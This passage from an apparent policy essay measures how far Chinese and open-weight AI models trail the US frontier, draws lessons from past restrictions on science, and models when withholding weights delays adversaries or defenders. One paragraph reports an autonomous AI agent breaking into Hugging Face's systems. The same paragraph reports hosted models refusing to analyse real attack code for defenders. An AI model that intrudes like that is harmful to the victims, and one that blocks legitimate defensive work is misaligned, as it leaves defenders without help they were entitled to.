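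Between 2023 and 2025, Chinese models were on average about seven months behind American ones, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model matched until May 2024. The average lag is longer for Chinese models than for open models as a group, largely because the best open models early in this period were American. By the end of 2025 nearly all the leading Chinese models were open, so the two comparisons increasingly covered the same models.

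US government testers have found a longer gap. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas, from mathematics to cybersecurity, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had already judged that DeepSeek's earlier models lagged, and in November 2025 it said the same of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it called the most capable Chinese model at the time.

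CAISI scores models with a method taken from school exams. It uses the results to estimate an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each question, so that the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))). On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. The difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve around 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

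*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, from 3 December. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If those dates are right, the best Chinese open model is now almost three months ahead of an open model from one of the richest companies in America.

### Why the measurements disagree

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models only two months old. CAISI's estimate of the lag is six months longer because it used different tests. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a mathematics test where GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on an unpublished programming test that CAISI had built, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy, even though it comes from a government with a stake in the race, because CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, whereas DeepSeek chose which results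 to report.

In mid-2026, open models were about four to six months behind the closed frontier on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. The lag is longer on private tests because developers can't so easily train a model on problems that closely resemble the test, or keep adjusting the model until its score goes up. The estimates measure the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing the same score, usually in steps of five percentage points.

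The private tests may slightly exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which run the models badly. But the tests may also understate the gap in ordinary work, because laboratories train their models on tasks that are easy to grade automatically, and most test questions are of that kind.

The gap also varies by skill. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had upset the assumption that China was six to 12 months behind. Kimi K3 had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a public ranking of text answers. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, found Kimi K3 far below the best American models in cyberattacks. Models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working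 attacks. The best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

The British institute AISI had previously measured, in months, how far open models trailed closed ones in cyber skills. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert some 20 hours, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. Open models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. But in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a different set of tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months in another skill, working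 out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jump in cyber skills that two closed models had made in April. The same caution applies to nearly all of these figures, which show the age of the closed models that open models can match today, not how long today's best closed model will keep its lead. An average catch-up time leaves out any advance that nobody has matched yet.

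### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods, each with its own tests, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading model in each period. That time roughly halved from each period to the next. But the leading companies have also been releasing models more often, and the gap has hardly changed when measured by the number of their releases.

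| Leading model | Open model that matched it | Time to match | Average time between leading releases | Releases behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| o1 | DeepSeek R1, updated | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

The 17 months run from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release to developers in March 2023. Releases differ in size, so they are only a rough measure of the gap. The starting model also matters. GPT-5.2 was the stronger model on Cloutier and colleagues' tests of the latest period, and open models needed six months, or about 3.6 releases, to match it. Epoch AI's index also suggests that little has changed. The average gap was seven points in the October 2025 study and eight in 2026, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

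A gap in months also depends on what the leading developer chooses to do. OpenAI spent much of 2023 and 2024 making GPT-4 cheaper and faster, and open models caught up partly because the best models were barely improving. On the private and public benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, a different pattern from Cloutier and colleagues' figures. With so few models at the top, one strong release can make a trend appear or disappear.

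### From lag to delay

Every lag above runs from one public release to another, but a developer has a capability before releasing it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in the middle of February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, it held the model for 114 days before the release of Fable. The lag between finished models is the lag between releases plus the leader's waiting time, minus the follower's. If the leader waits four months to release a model, and the follower releases a matching one four months later after waiting one month itself, the follower finished seven months behind. The leader's staff, and any government with access to its unreleased models, would have had the capability seven months before the follower did.

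Even a perfectly measured lag would not show how much longer the rival would have taken under an access restriction. Imagine two Chinese laboratories that are each four months behind. One found all its methods itself, so closing American research would not slow it. Reading American papers saves the other three months, so without them it would be seven months behind. Their test scores would look the same. Cottier could estimate a counterfactual delay for GPT-3 only because he asked the people involved what they had been planning and what had changed their minds. Nobody has published a similar study of Moonshot or DeepSeek.

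How lags change when secrecy changes would be more informative than the length of a lag alone. The leading American companies have published much less about their methods since GPT-4 came out, and open models have not fallen further behind by Cloutier and colleagues' measure. This supports the sceptics, but only weakly, because other things changed too. Chinese laboratories hired more researchers, distilled American models and published their methods for one another to use, and any of these could have hidden a delay that secrecy caused.

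## What happened when science was closed off before?

AI companies have gradually withdrawn from publishing while much else has changed. In a few earlier cases, researchers lost access to research far more suddenly, which makes the effects easier to see.

### The First World War and the boycott

When war broke out in 1914, science split into an Allied camp, led by Britain, France and later the US, and a Central camp, led by Germany. Journals arrived late and organisers cancelled conferences. After the war, Allied scientists deliberately kept the split going by boycotting their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926 to punish them for supporting the war effort. Each camp lost touch with most of the other's recent work, though nobody had singled out particular discoveries.

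Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the loss of access to foreign research partly from the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals. Before World War I, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. The delay was about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

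Scientists also cited recent work from the enemy camp much less. Its share of their references fell by about 85 percent relative to the share from their own country. They went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers much as before, so most had probably not seen the newer ones, though some may have refused to cite an enemy.

To measure how losing access affected output, Iaria and his co-authors compared scientists who had relied heavily on research from the enemy camp with scientists who had not. They judged this by the frontier research each field in each country had cited before the war, counting a paper as frontier research if it ended up among the most cited in its field. American biochemists had relied heavily on Germany, and 32 percent of their frontier citations went to the enemy camp, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country,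 so if the biochemists' output fell further, lost access is a likely reason. The full comparison covers 8,734 university scientists in both camps from 1905 to 1930. It accounts for each scientist's usual output and for anything that affected all scientists in a given year.

After 1914, American biochemists published 33 percent fewer papers a year, relative to the biologists. For Italian physicists, who had depended on research from the enemy camp more than almost anyone, the estimated loss was 55 percent. In fields like American biochemistry, the chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination fell by about its entire pre-war level, though this result rests on only 234 nominees. Losing the top 1 percent of papers did about twice as much damage as losing the top 3 percent, so most of the harm came from losing a small number of papers.

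This is the best evidence that cutting access slows science, with a large sample and a proper comparison group. The result holds without the chemists, many of whom were working on poison gas. Scientists who depended on foreign work didn't die in greater numbers than others, and their fields had been gaining on the rest before 1914, so an earlier decline can't explain the drop.

There are two reasons for caution. Scientists lost journals, conferences and visits all at once, so the study can't show what losing the papers alone would have done. Some of the damage may also have come from general wartime disruption of foreign contacts, because scientists who had depended on friendly foreign countries seem to have suffered too, about half as much as those who had depended on the enemy. When the frontier is defined as the top 1 percent, the difference between the two groups could be chance (p =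 0.136).

A fall in papers also differs from a delay, though one can be roughly converted into the other. A field working at two-thirds of its normal speed needs 18 months to make a year's progress.

Both sides suffered. The estimates combine Allied and Central scientists, and the biochemists and physicists in the examples belonged to the camp that organised the boycott. If anything, citations of enemy work changed slightly more among Allied scientists than among Central ones. In the dependent fields, output had still not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. But each camp had lost the other's work, so a country that stops publishing but can still read its rival's papers should suffer less, unless the rival stops publishing too.

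### Szilard's campaign

The physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, tried to close off a much narrower subject, nuclear chain reactions, and only from the dictatorships. He had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, and in 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart used letters and interviews to trace what followed.

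In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split uranium. Physicists then urgently needed to know whether fission released neutrons, which could split more atoms. Only two groups were doing experiments that could answer this, one around Enrico Fermi and Szilard at Columbia University in New York and the other under Frédéric Joliot in Paris.

Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February 1939 to raise the idea of secrecy. The French didn't reply, and in March they published the news that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing but had asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. At the end of March Szilard and a friend cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing, and cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately.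 Two leading British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

The plan failed because the French laboratory, one of only a handful involved, refused to join. Its scientists didn't believe everyone would keep to such a pact, and a mistaken press release had convinced them that an American group had already announced their result. They also feared losing the credit, and with it the money for research on nuclear power. On 22 April they published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

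Self-censorship worked better a year later, when much of Europe was at war. Szilard held back a paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi thought secrecy was absurd but agreed not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper predicting the material later called plutonium. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published an essential step towards plutonium without seeing the connection, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government help.

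### Did the graphite secret matter?

If withholding any result misled Germany, it was most likely Fermi's carbon measurement. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured neutron absorption in German graphite and found it too high. The German programme settled on heavy water but never got enough. Weart wrote that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

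Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute that Bothe was misled. Physicists on both sides calculated absorption from how far neutrons travelled through graphite and how strongly carbon scatters them. Both sides used too low a value for scattering, so both overestimated absorption by about 20 percent. Correcting the error still gives 7.7 millibarns (a unit for the chance of absorption) for the German graphite, compared with 4.1 for the best American graphite and 3.2 for pure carbon.

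The main cause was boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly and which manufacturers couldn't remove by heating. American manufacturers could use an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Siemens had also used American coke, but its supply stopped in January 1940, and the company increasingly had to use coke made from coal. Park et al. conclude that Bothe was right that the graphite he had was impractical.

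If so, the Germans could have learned from Fermi's figure only that purer graphite was worth looking for, and they already had hints of this. Werner Heisenberg had predicted in 1939 that carbon would absorb very few neutrons, and within months of Bothe's experiment Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen had found the boron. A published American measurement would have made those hints much harder to ignore, and a Siemens manager later claimed that the company could have supplied a little purer graphite in 1940. Secrecy may therefore have caused some delay, but the shortage of pure material probably mattered more.

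Even a working reactor would not have given Germany a bomb soon. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (2023) finds that the Germans did no work on a bomb or on plutonium. MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, which seems fair. His efforts may also have hindered the British, who were allies. They too thought carbon was an unlikely choice, and Weart suggests that Fermi's figure could have changed their minds.

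In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals. He took their absence as a sign that the West was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flerov had published an important discovery about uranium in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and Ptak, a bookseller who deals in old scientific papers, relays an account in which the lack of any American response was another clue.

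Flerov's letter may not have had much influence. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's interest to its spies, who had reported on the British and American work soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Spies later got much more, including the design of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the Americans.

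### Secret patents

In July 1940 Congress gave the US Patent Office the power to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. The office suspended their applications, and anyone who broke an order risked up to two years in prison. By the end of the war it had issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patents filed, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. The orders were meant to hide inventions from the enemy, but they also hid them from most Americans. In November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the orders at once.

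Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to study the effects of secrecy. He compared inventions that were secret for a long time with those that were secret only briefly. An application from 1940 might have waited five years for release, and one from 1945 only a few months. Simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents eventually received 2.6 more citations than others of the same type and year, when the average was 4.6. Gross also had a comparison group of about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but decided not to restrict.

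In the sample as a whole, he found no effect of secrecy on later inventions. But among inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to get a later citation than those from 1940. Patents in the comparison group showed no such pattern. The difference was clearest among citing patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work but not permanently prevented it. Government contractors may have been unaffected because they could get permission to share secret inventions with one another.

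Secrecy also affected what companies patented and sold. Companies with many secrecy orders tended to stop patenting in the affected fields until at least 1960, especially if they were small and had no government contract. Gross also searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

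The orders did keep the inventions out of public view. Until 1945, new technical words from the secret patents appeared in books and other patents no more often than other new words did. Their use jumped that year. But Gross could measure only what the public read. Soviet spies didn't depend on the Patent Office, and in 1944 Julius Rosenberg gave them a working proximity fuse, one of the most closely guarded American devices of the war. The study therefore provides good evidence of the harm secrecy did at home but little evidence of how much it delayed an enemy.

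### The fight over cryptography

In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, found that university researchers were inventing codes and publishing them. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The next year three researchers at MIT found a practical method, now called RSA. Readers of *Scientific American* could get the paper describing it by sending MIT a stamped envelope.

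In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society IEEE, warning that researchers who published cryptography work or presented it to foreigners might be breaking the arms export rules. Meyer wrote as a private member of the society, and the NSA denied being behind the letter. MIT stopped mailing the RSA paper for several months. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' work himself because a university lawyer thought the students would be more exposed to prosecution than he would.

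The government then tried secrecy orders. In 1978 it placed one on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and another on a cheap voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government withdrew them within months. The same year, lawyers at the Justice Department advised that requiring scientists to get a licence before publishing ideas on cryptography would be unconstitutional.

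The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, turned to persuasion. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary scheme in which authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication but could ignore its objections. Many researchers cooperated, but Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. The scheme couldn't bind anyone who disliked it, or anyone abroad. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who put it on the internet.

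Software was even harder to contain. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. Since printed books were exempt from the export rules, supporters later published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US. The US government lifted most of the export controls in January 2000.

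The export controls affected ordinary users more than governments. For years, American companies weakened the encryption in products they sold abroad. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites, including American sites, into using this old "export-grade" encryption.

Nobody can say how much sooner strong encryption would have spread without the NSA's efforts, because there is no comparison group. But two results that were kept secret give some idea of how long secrecy can last. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, worked out what was essentially RSA. GCHQ didn't tell the public until 1997, but the MIT group found it independently less than four years after Cocks. By 1974 researchers at IBM knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and they kept quiet about it after talking to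 the NSA. That secret lasted much longer, until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990.

The difference probably arose partly because hardly anyone outside governments and a few companies was studying how to attack such ciphers in the 1970s. In both cases the discoverers also kept quiet from the start, whereas most of the NSA's attempts at restraint came after Diffie and Hellman had published the central idea.

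### The Corson panel

By 1980 American officials were worried that the Soviet Union was benefiting from open science. That year they made the organisers of a conference on computer memory withdraw invitations to scientists from the Soviet bloc. The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel to examine the problem. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, led the panel, and its members included former defence officials.

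In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology with military uses, but found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for a very small part of it. Most of the damage came through other routes, such as espionage, illegal sales and legal purchases of equipment. The panel heard classified briefings from the intelligence agencies, but these mostly described individual cases, so "very small" was a well-informed judgement not based on a count.

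The panel recommended "security by accomplishment" over security by secrecy. It argued that America was ahead because its scientists and companies made rapid progress, partly by criticising and building on one another's work. Broad controls would slow them down while denying the Soviet Union little. The Reagan administration largely adopted this view in NSDD-189.

The argument was especially strong when applied to the Soviet Union, whose industry was slow to turn research into products. It is weaker when applied to a rival that uses published research as quickly as DeepSeek used Gloeckle's method.

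The panel did accept limited controls on some unclassified research if it met four conditions. The field had to be moving quickly from science to application, the work had to have direct military uses or concern production methods, and the Soviet Union had to stand to gain a significant military benefit in the near term. Finally, the US had to be the only source, apart from friendly countries with equally secure controls. Some AI research probably meets the first three conditions. Published AI research would usually fail the fourth because so much of it comes from China, but a method known only to a few American companies might meet it.

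### How AI compares

| | Producers | Rare materials | Speed of copying | The rival's own strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, 1914–1926 | Many, with Germany dominant in some fields | Few | Weeks by post before the war | Strong on both sides |
| Fission, 1939–1942 | Two groups for the first key measurement | Uranium, and pure graphite or heavy water | Years to build a reactor or bomb | Excellent German physicists, small programme |
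| Secret patents, 1940–1945 | Many firms | Varied | Varied | Strong German industry |
| Cryptography, 1976–2000 | A few agencies, then universities worldwide | None | Minutes for software | Strong Soviet codemakers |
| AI, 2026 | Thousands of groups for papers, a few companies for leading models | Advanced chips | Minutes for weights, months for methods | Strong Chinese laboratories, short of chips |

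Open AI research looks most like cryptography after 1976. Universities in many countries produce it, and anyone can copy a paper or program. A government that restricted it now would be starting late, as the NSA did. In 1939 Szilard needed the agreement of only a few laboratories and still failed because of one, so a similar pact among thousands of AI groups would have almost no chance.

The unpublished methods of the leading AI companies are closer to fission research in 1940, when a few people who knew one another could keep a secret. Both also depend on scarce materials. A laboratory without enough chips can't fully use a leaked method, just as a German physicist with Fermi's figure would still have needed pure graphite. But most industries have no use for the special materials a reactor needs, while companies all over the world buy AI chips for ordinary business. So a chip shortage only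 slows Chinese laboratories down, whereas the lack of a good moderator stopped the German reactor altogether.

Copying is much faster now than in any of the wartime cases. The delays at Harvard arose because journals travelled by ship, and no government could now keep a public paper from foreign readers for 500 days. Secrecy today has to begin before publication, so it also keeps the work from researchers at home, as the patent orders did. If the company already keeps its best methods to itself, most of that harm has been done.

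A strong rival can discover more by itself, which shortens the delay from restrictions, but its work is also more useful to the country trying to shut it out. American biochemists suffered after 1914 because German biochemistry was so good. Many of the most-cited AI papers now have Chinese authors, so American researchers would lose a lot if China closed its research in return.

A break like that could also make restrictions look more effective than they were. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is six months behind an American one, and a mutual break slows both to two-thirds of their former speed. The Chinese laboratory would then need nine months to reach the American laboratory's current level. The American lead would have grown by half in months, although the gap in ability would not have changed.

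## Who is delayed: rival states, small groups or defenders?

The US patent orders of the 1940s hid inventions from most American companies, while Soviet spies obtained a working proximity fuse. A restriction can therefore delay other people more than the adversary it is meant to delay. This matters most when the withheld research is also useful for defence. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help people exploit or fix them.

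### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a framework for judging whether a publication is more useful to attackers, who want to misuse research, or to defenders, who want to prevent misuse. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another, and whether they could use it. They ask the same about defenders, and also whether a good fix exists and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it. The framework covers only security, so a publication that does badly on it might still be worthwhile for its benefits to science or the economy.

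Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the common argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, since otherwise every author can use the others as an excuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises a related problem with open weights, where each release may add little to the risk from existing models but many releases together can add a lot. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice is sensible for a profession that can agree on common rules, but a government deciding alone can't follow it because foreign laboratories may publish anyway.

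In 2019, OpenAI held back GPT-2 and released it in stages, calling this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics also drew on computer security, replying that attackers could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed one to study.

The case for disclosing software flaws is strong. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding a flaw is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

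Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this carries over to AI, since AI misuse often exploits human habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. No patch can stop people from recognising one another by voice, and the habit is too useful to give up. A company could use software to detect fake voices, but it would have to monitor its calls and tolerate false alarms. Attackers can use detectors too. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help detect it. When they used a detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector had trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with potential for misuse would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

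The comparison with software has become more complicated since 2020. Much of the worry in 2026 is about models that attack software, which can be patched, so the argument for disclosure now seems to fit AI better. But people can no longer write patches as fast as models find flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws, so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them by 22 May. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since maintainers normally get 90 days, but some had already asked it to slow down. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June. This helps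 most where those organisations can fix their own code.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps people who can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and where it falls depends on what researchers publish. An original insight is most useful to strong laboratories that would have missed it. Code helps weaker groups more, because a strong laboratory could write its own from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Withholding a paper will therefore mostly delay strong rivals, if it delays anyone, while withholding weights will mostly delay weaker groups.

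### Commey's model

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns some of these considerations into mathematics. The model is about weights, not papers. A laboratory already has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it has four options:

- keep the weights and control who may use the model
- give selected defenders a head start, then publish the weights
- publish the weights at once, with safeguards against misuse
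- publish them at once with minimal restrictions

Sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, but the safeguards still deter some opportunistic adversaries, who use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are numerous and scattered, and include many independent software maintainers.

If the laboratory keeps the weights, adversaries and defenders look for a substitute. Commey assumes that each finds one at a constant rate *λ*, so the search time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1/*λ* years. If an actor has several independent routes, such as theft, distillation or a competitor's release, the rates of those routes add together, as in the earlier waiting-time example.

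The model then measures how much access each actor gets over time, counting early access for more. With a discount rate *ρ*, an actor that finds a substitute at time *T* gets access worth e^(−*ρT*)/*ρ* from then on. Averaging over all the possible values of *T* gives

*A* = *λ*/(*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)).

Someone who has the model from the start gets a total discounted benefit of 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the yearly discount rate. Commey's baseline value for *ρ* is 0.35, so access a year from now counts for about 70 percent as much as access today.

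| | Sophisticated adversary | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding a substitute, per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Expected wait | 13 months | 17 months |
| Access if the laboratory keeps the weights | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| Access if it publishes them | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Access lost through restriction | 0.77 | 0.95 |

At the rates Commey chose for illustration, restriction makes defenders lose almost a quarter more access than the adversary does. This follows directly from those rates, because whichever side is slower to find a substitute always loses more.

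The 17-month wait for defenders may be realistic for a model like Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. It is much too long for a model sold to the public, because most defenders can subscribe on the first day. An adversary can also subscribe, using fraudulent accounts, but at greater risk of losing access.

Subscribing doesn't always help, however. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The agent ran mainly on an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 of the agent's recorded actions, but the commercial hosted models they tried refused to process real attack code. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on their own machines. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen,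 so the incident shows only that they can delay a defender during an attack.

If defenders find substitutes faster than the adversary, the result reverses. When the capability is equally useful to both, Commey compares how much release raises each actor's chance of having it after a year, which is e^(−*λ*) for an actor that finds substitutes at rate *λ*. With rates of 0.2 for the adversary and 1.5 for the defenders, release adds about 0.82 to the adversary's chance and 0.22 to the defenders'. An isolated adversary facing well-connected defenders would fit these rates. Even a fast adversary can gain more from release if the model is much better for attack than for defence. In Commey's example, the adversary's rate is 2 and the defenders' is 0.5, but the capability is five times as useful to the adversary. Weighted by usefulness, the adversary gains 0.68 and the defenders gain 0.61.

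### How fast the adversary has to be

Faster access for the adversary doesn't by itself make release the better choice, because release also helps opportunistic criminals and can't be undone. In a simplified version of the model, Commey shows that the better choice switches at most once as the adversary gets faster, from controlled access to release.

Let *H* be the total harm the adversary could do if it had the model from the start, and let *N* be the net value of everything else that release changes, such as help for defenders, minus misuse by opportunists. Release is better if the adversary's rate of finding a substitute is above *ρ*(*H*/*N* − 1). With Commey's discount rate and *N* equal to half of *H*, release is better if the adversary would find a substitute in less than 2.9 years on average. The limit falls to 11 months if *N* is a quarter of *H*, and to less than four months if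 it is a tenth. The more harm an adversary could do with the model, the sooner it must be likely to find a substitute for release to be better. If *N* is negative, release is never better, however quickly the adversary could find a substitute.

If a state already has an equivalent model, withholding another one doesn't reduce what the state can do, but it does deprive defenders of a tool. Restriction can then be justified only if it prevents other harms, such as misuse by people who have no equivalent model.

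### Head starts for selected defenders

Giving defenders the model first seems an obvious compromise. In Commey's model it creates a head start only if they put protections in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate *μ*, the chance of this in a window of *τ* years is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

Take a deliberately unfavourable case in which defenders need two years on average and the adversary needs three months, so *μ* is 0.5 and *λ* is 4. A one-year window then succeeds only 11 percent of the time, and extending it would hardly help, since even an endless window would succeed only one time in nine. At Commey's baseline, where selected defenders need about five months and the adversary almost 13, a one-year window succeeds about 70 percent of the time.

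Anthropic's figures allow a rough guess for open-source software. If maintainers had all 530 reports for six weeks and patched 75 in that time, their patching rate was about 1.3 per year. Against an adversary that needs six months on average, a one-year head start would succeed about 38 percent of the time. Many of the reports were probably newer, so the true patching rate may have been higher. But getting users to install a patch takes longer than writing it.

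### What the 2,048 runs show

Commey ran a fuller version of the model to compare the policies overall, using 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including each side's speed, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wide access. Commey then repeated this with narrower and wider input ranges.

| Policy | Share of runs where it is best, standard ranges | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
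| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Head start for defenders, then release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares show how much of the range Commey chose to examine favours each policy, not how likely each policy is to be the best one. Widening the ranges brings controlled access almost level with open weights, while narrowing them cuts its share to 7.7 percent. All the inputs are assumptions, and the quantities Commey lists as unmeasured include how long adversaries and defenders really need to get a substitute.

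How the results vary is more informative than the totals. Controlled access was best in 25.3 percent of the runs in which adversaries were in the slowest quarter relative to defenders, and in 12.9 percent of those in which they were in the fastest. The share rose from 2.5 percent in the runs with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2 percent in those with the most. If these patterns are right, a government deciding whether to withhold weights should worry less about how quickly a rival state could replace them and more about how many other people could misuse them.

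Commey's model has other important limits. It treats capability as all or nothing, so a rival with a slightly worse AI model counts as having either the full capability or none. It also treats the routes as independent, although a chip shortage, for example, would slow several of them at once.

### Papers instead of weights

Someone with the right hardware can download a model's weights and start using it quickly. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that a defender who does this avoids the developer's fees but still has to pay for compute, engineering and checking the results. Someone who has only the paper has to build the model first, which a strong laboratory may manage in months but a hospital probably never will.

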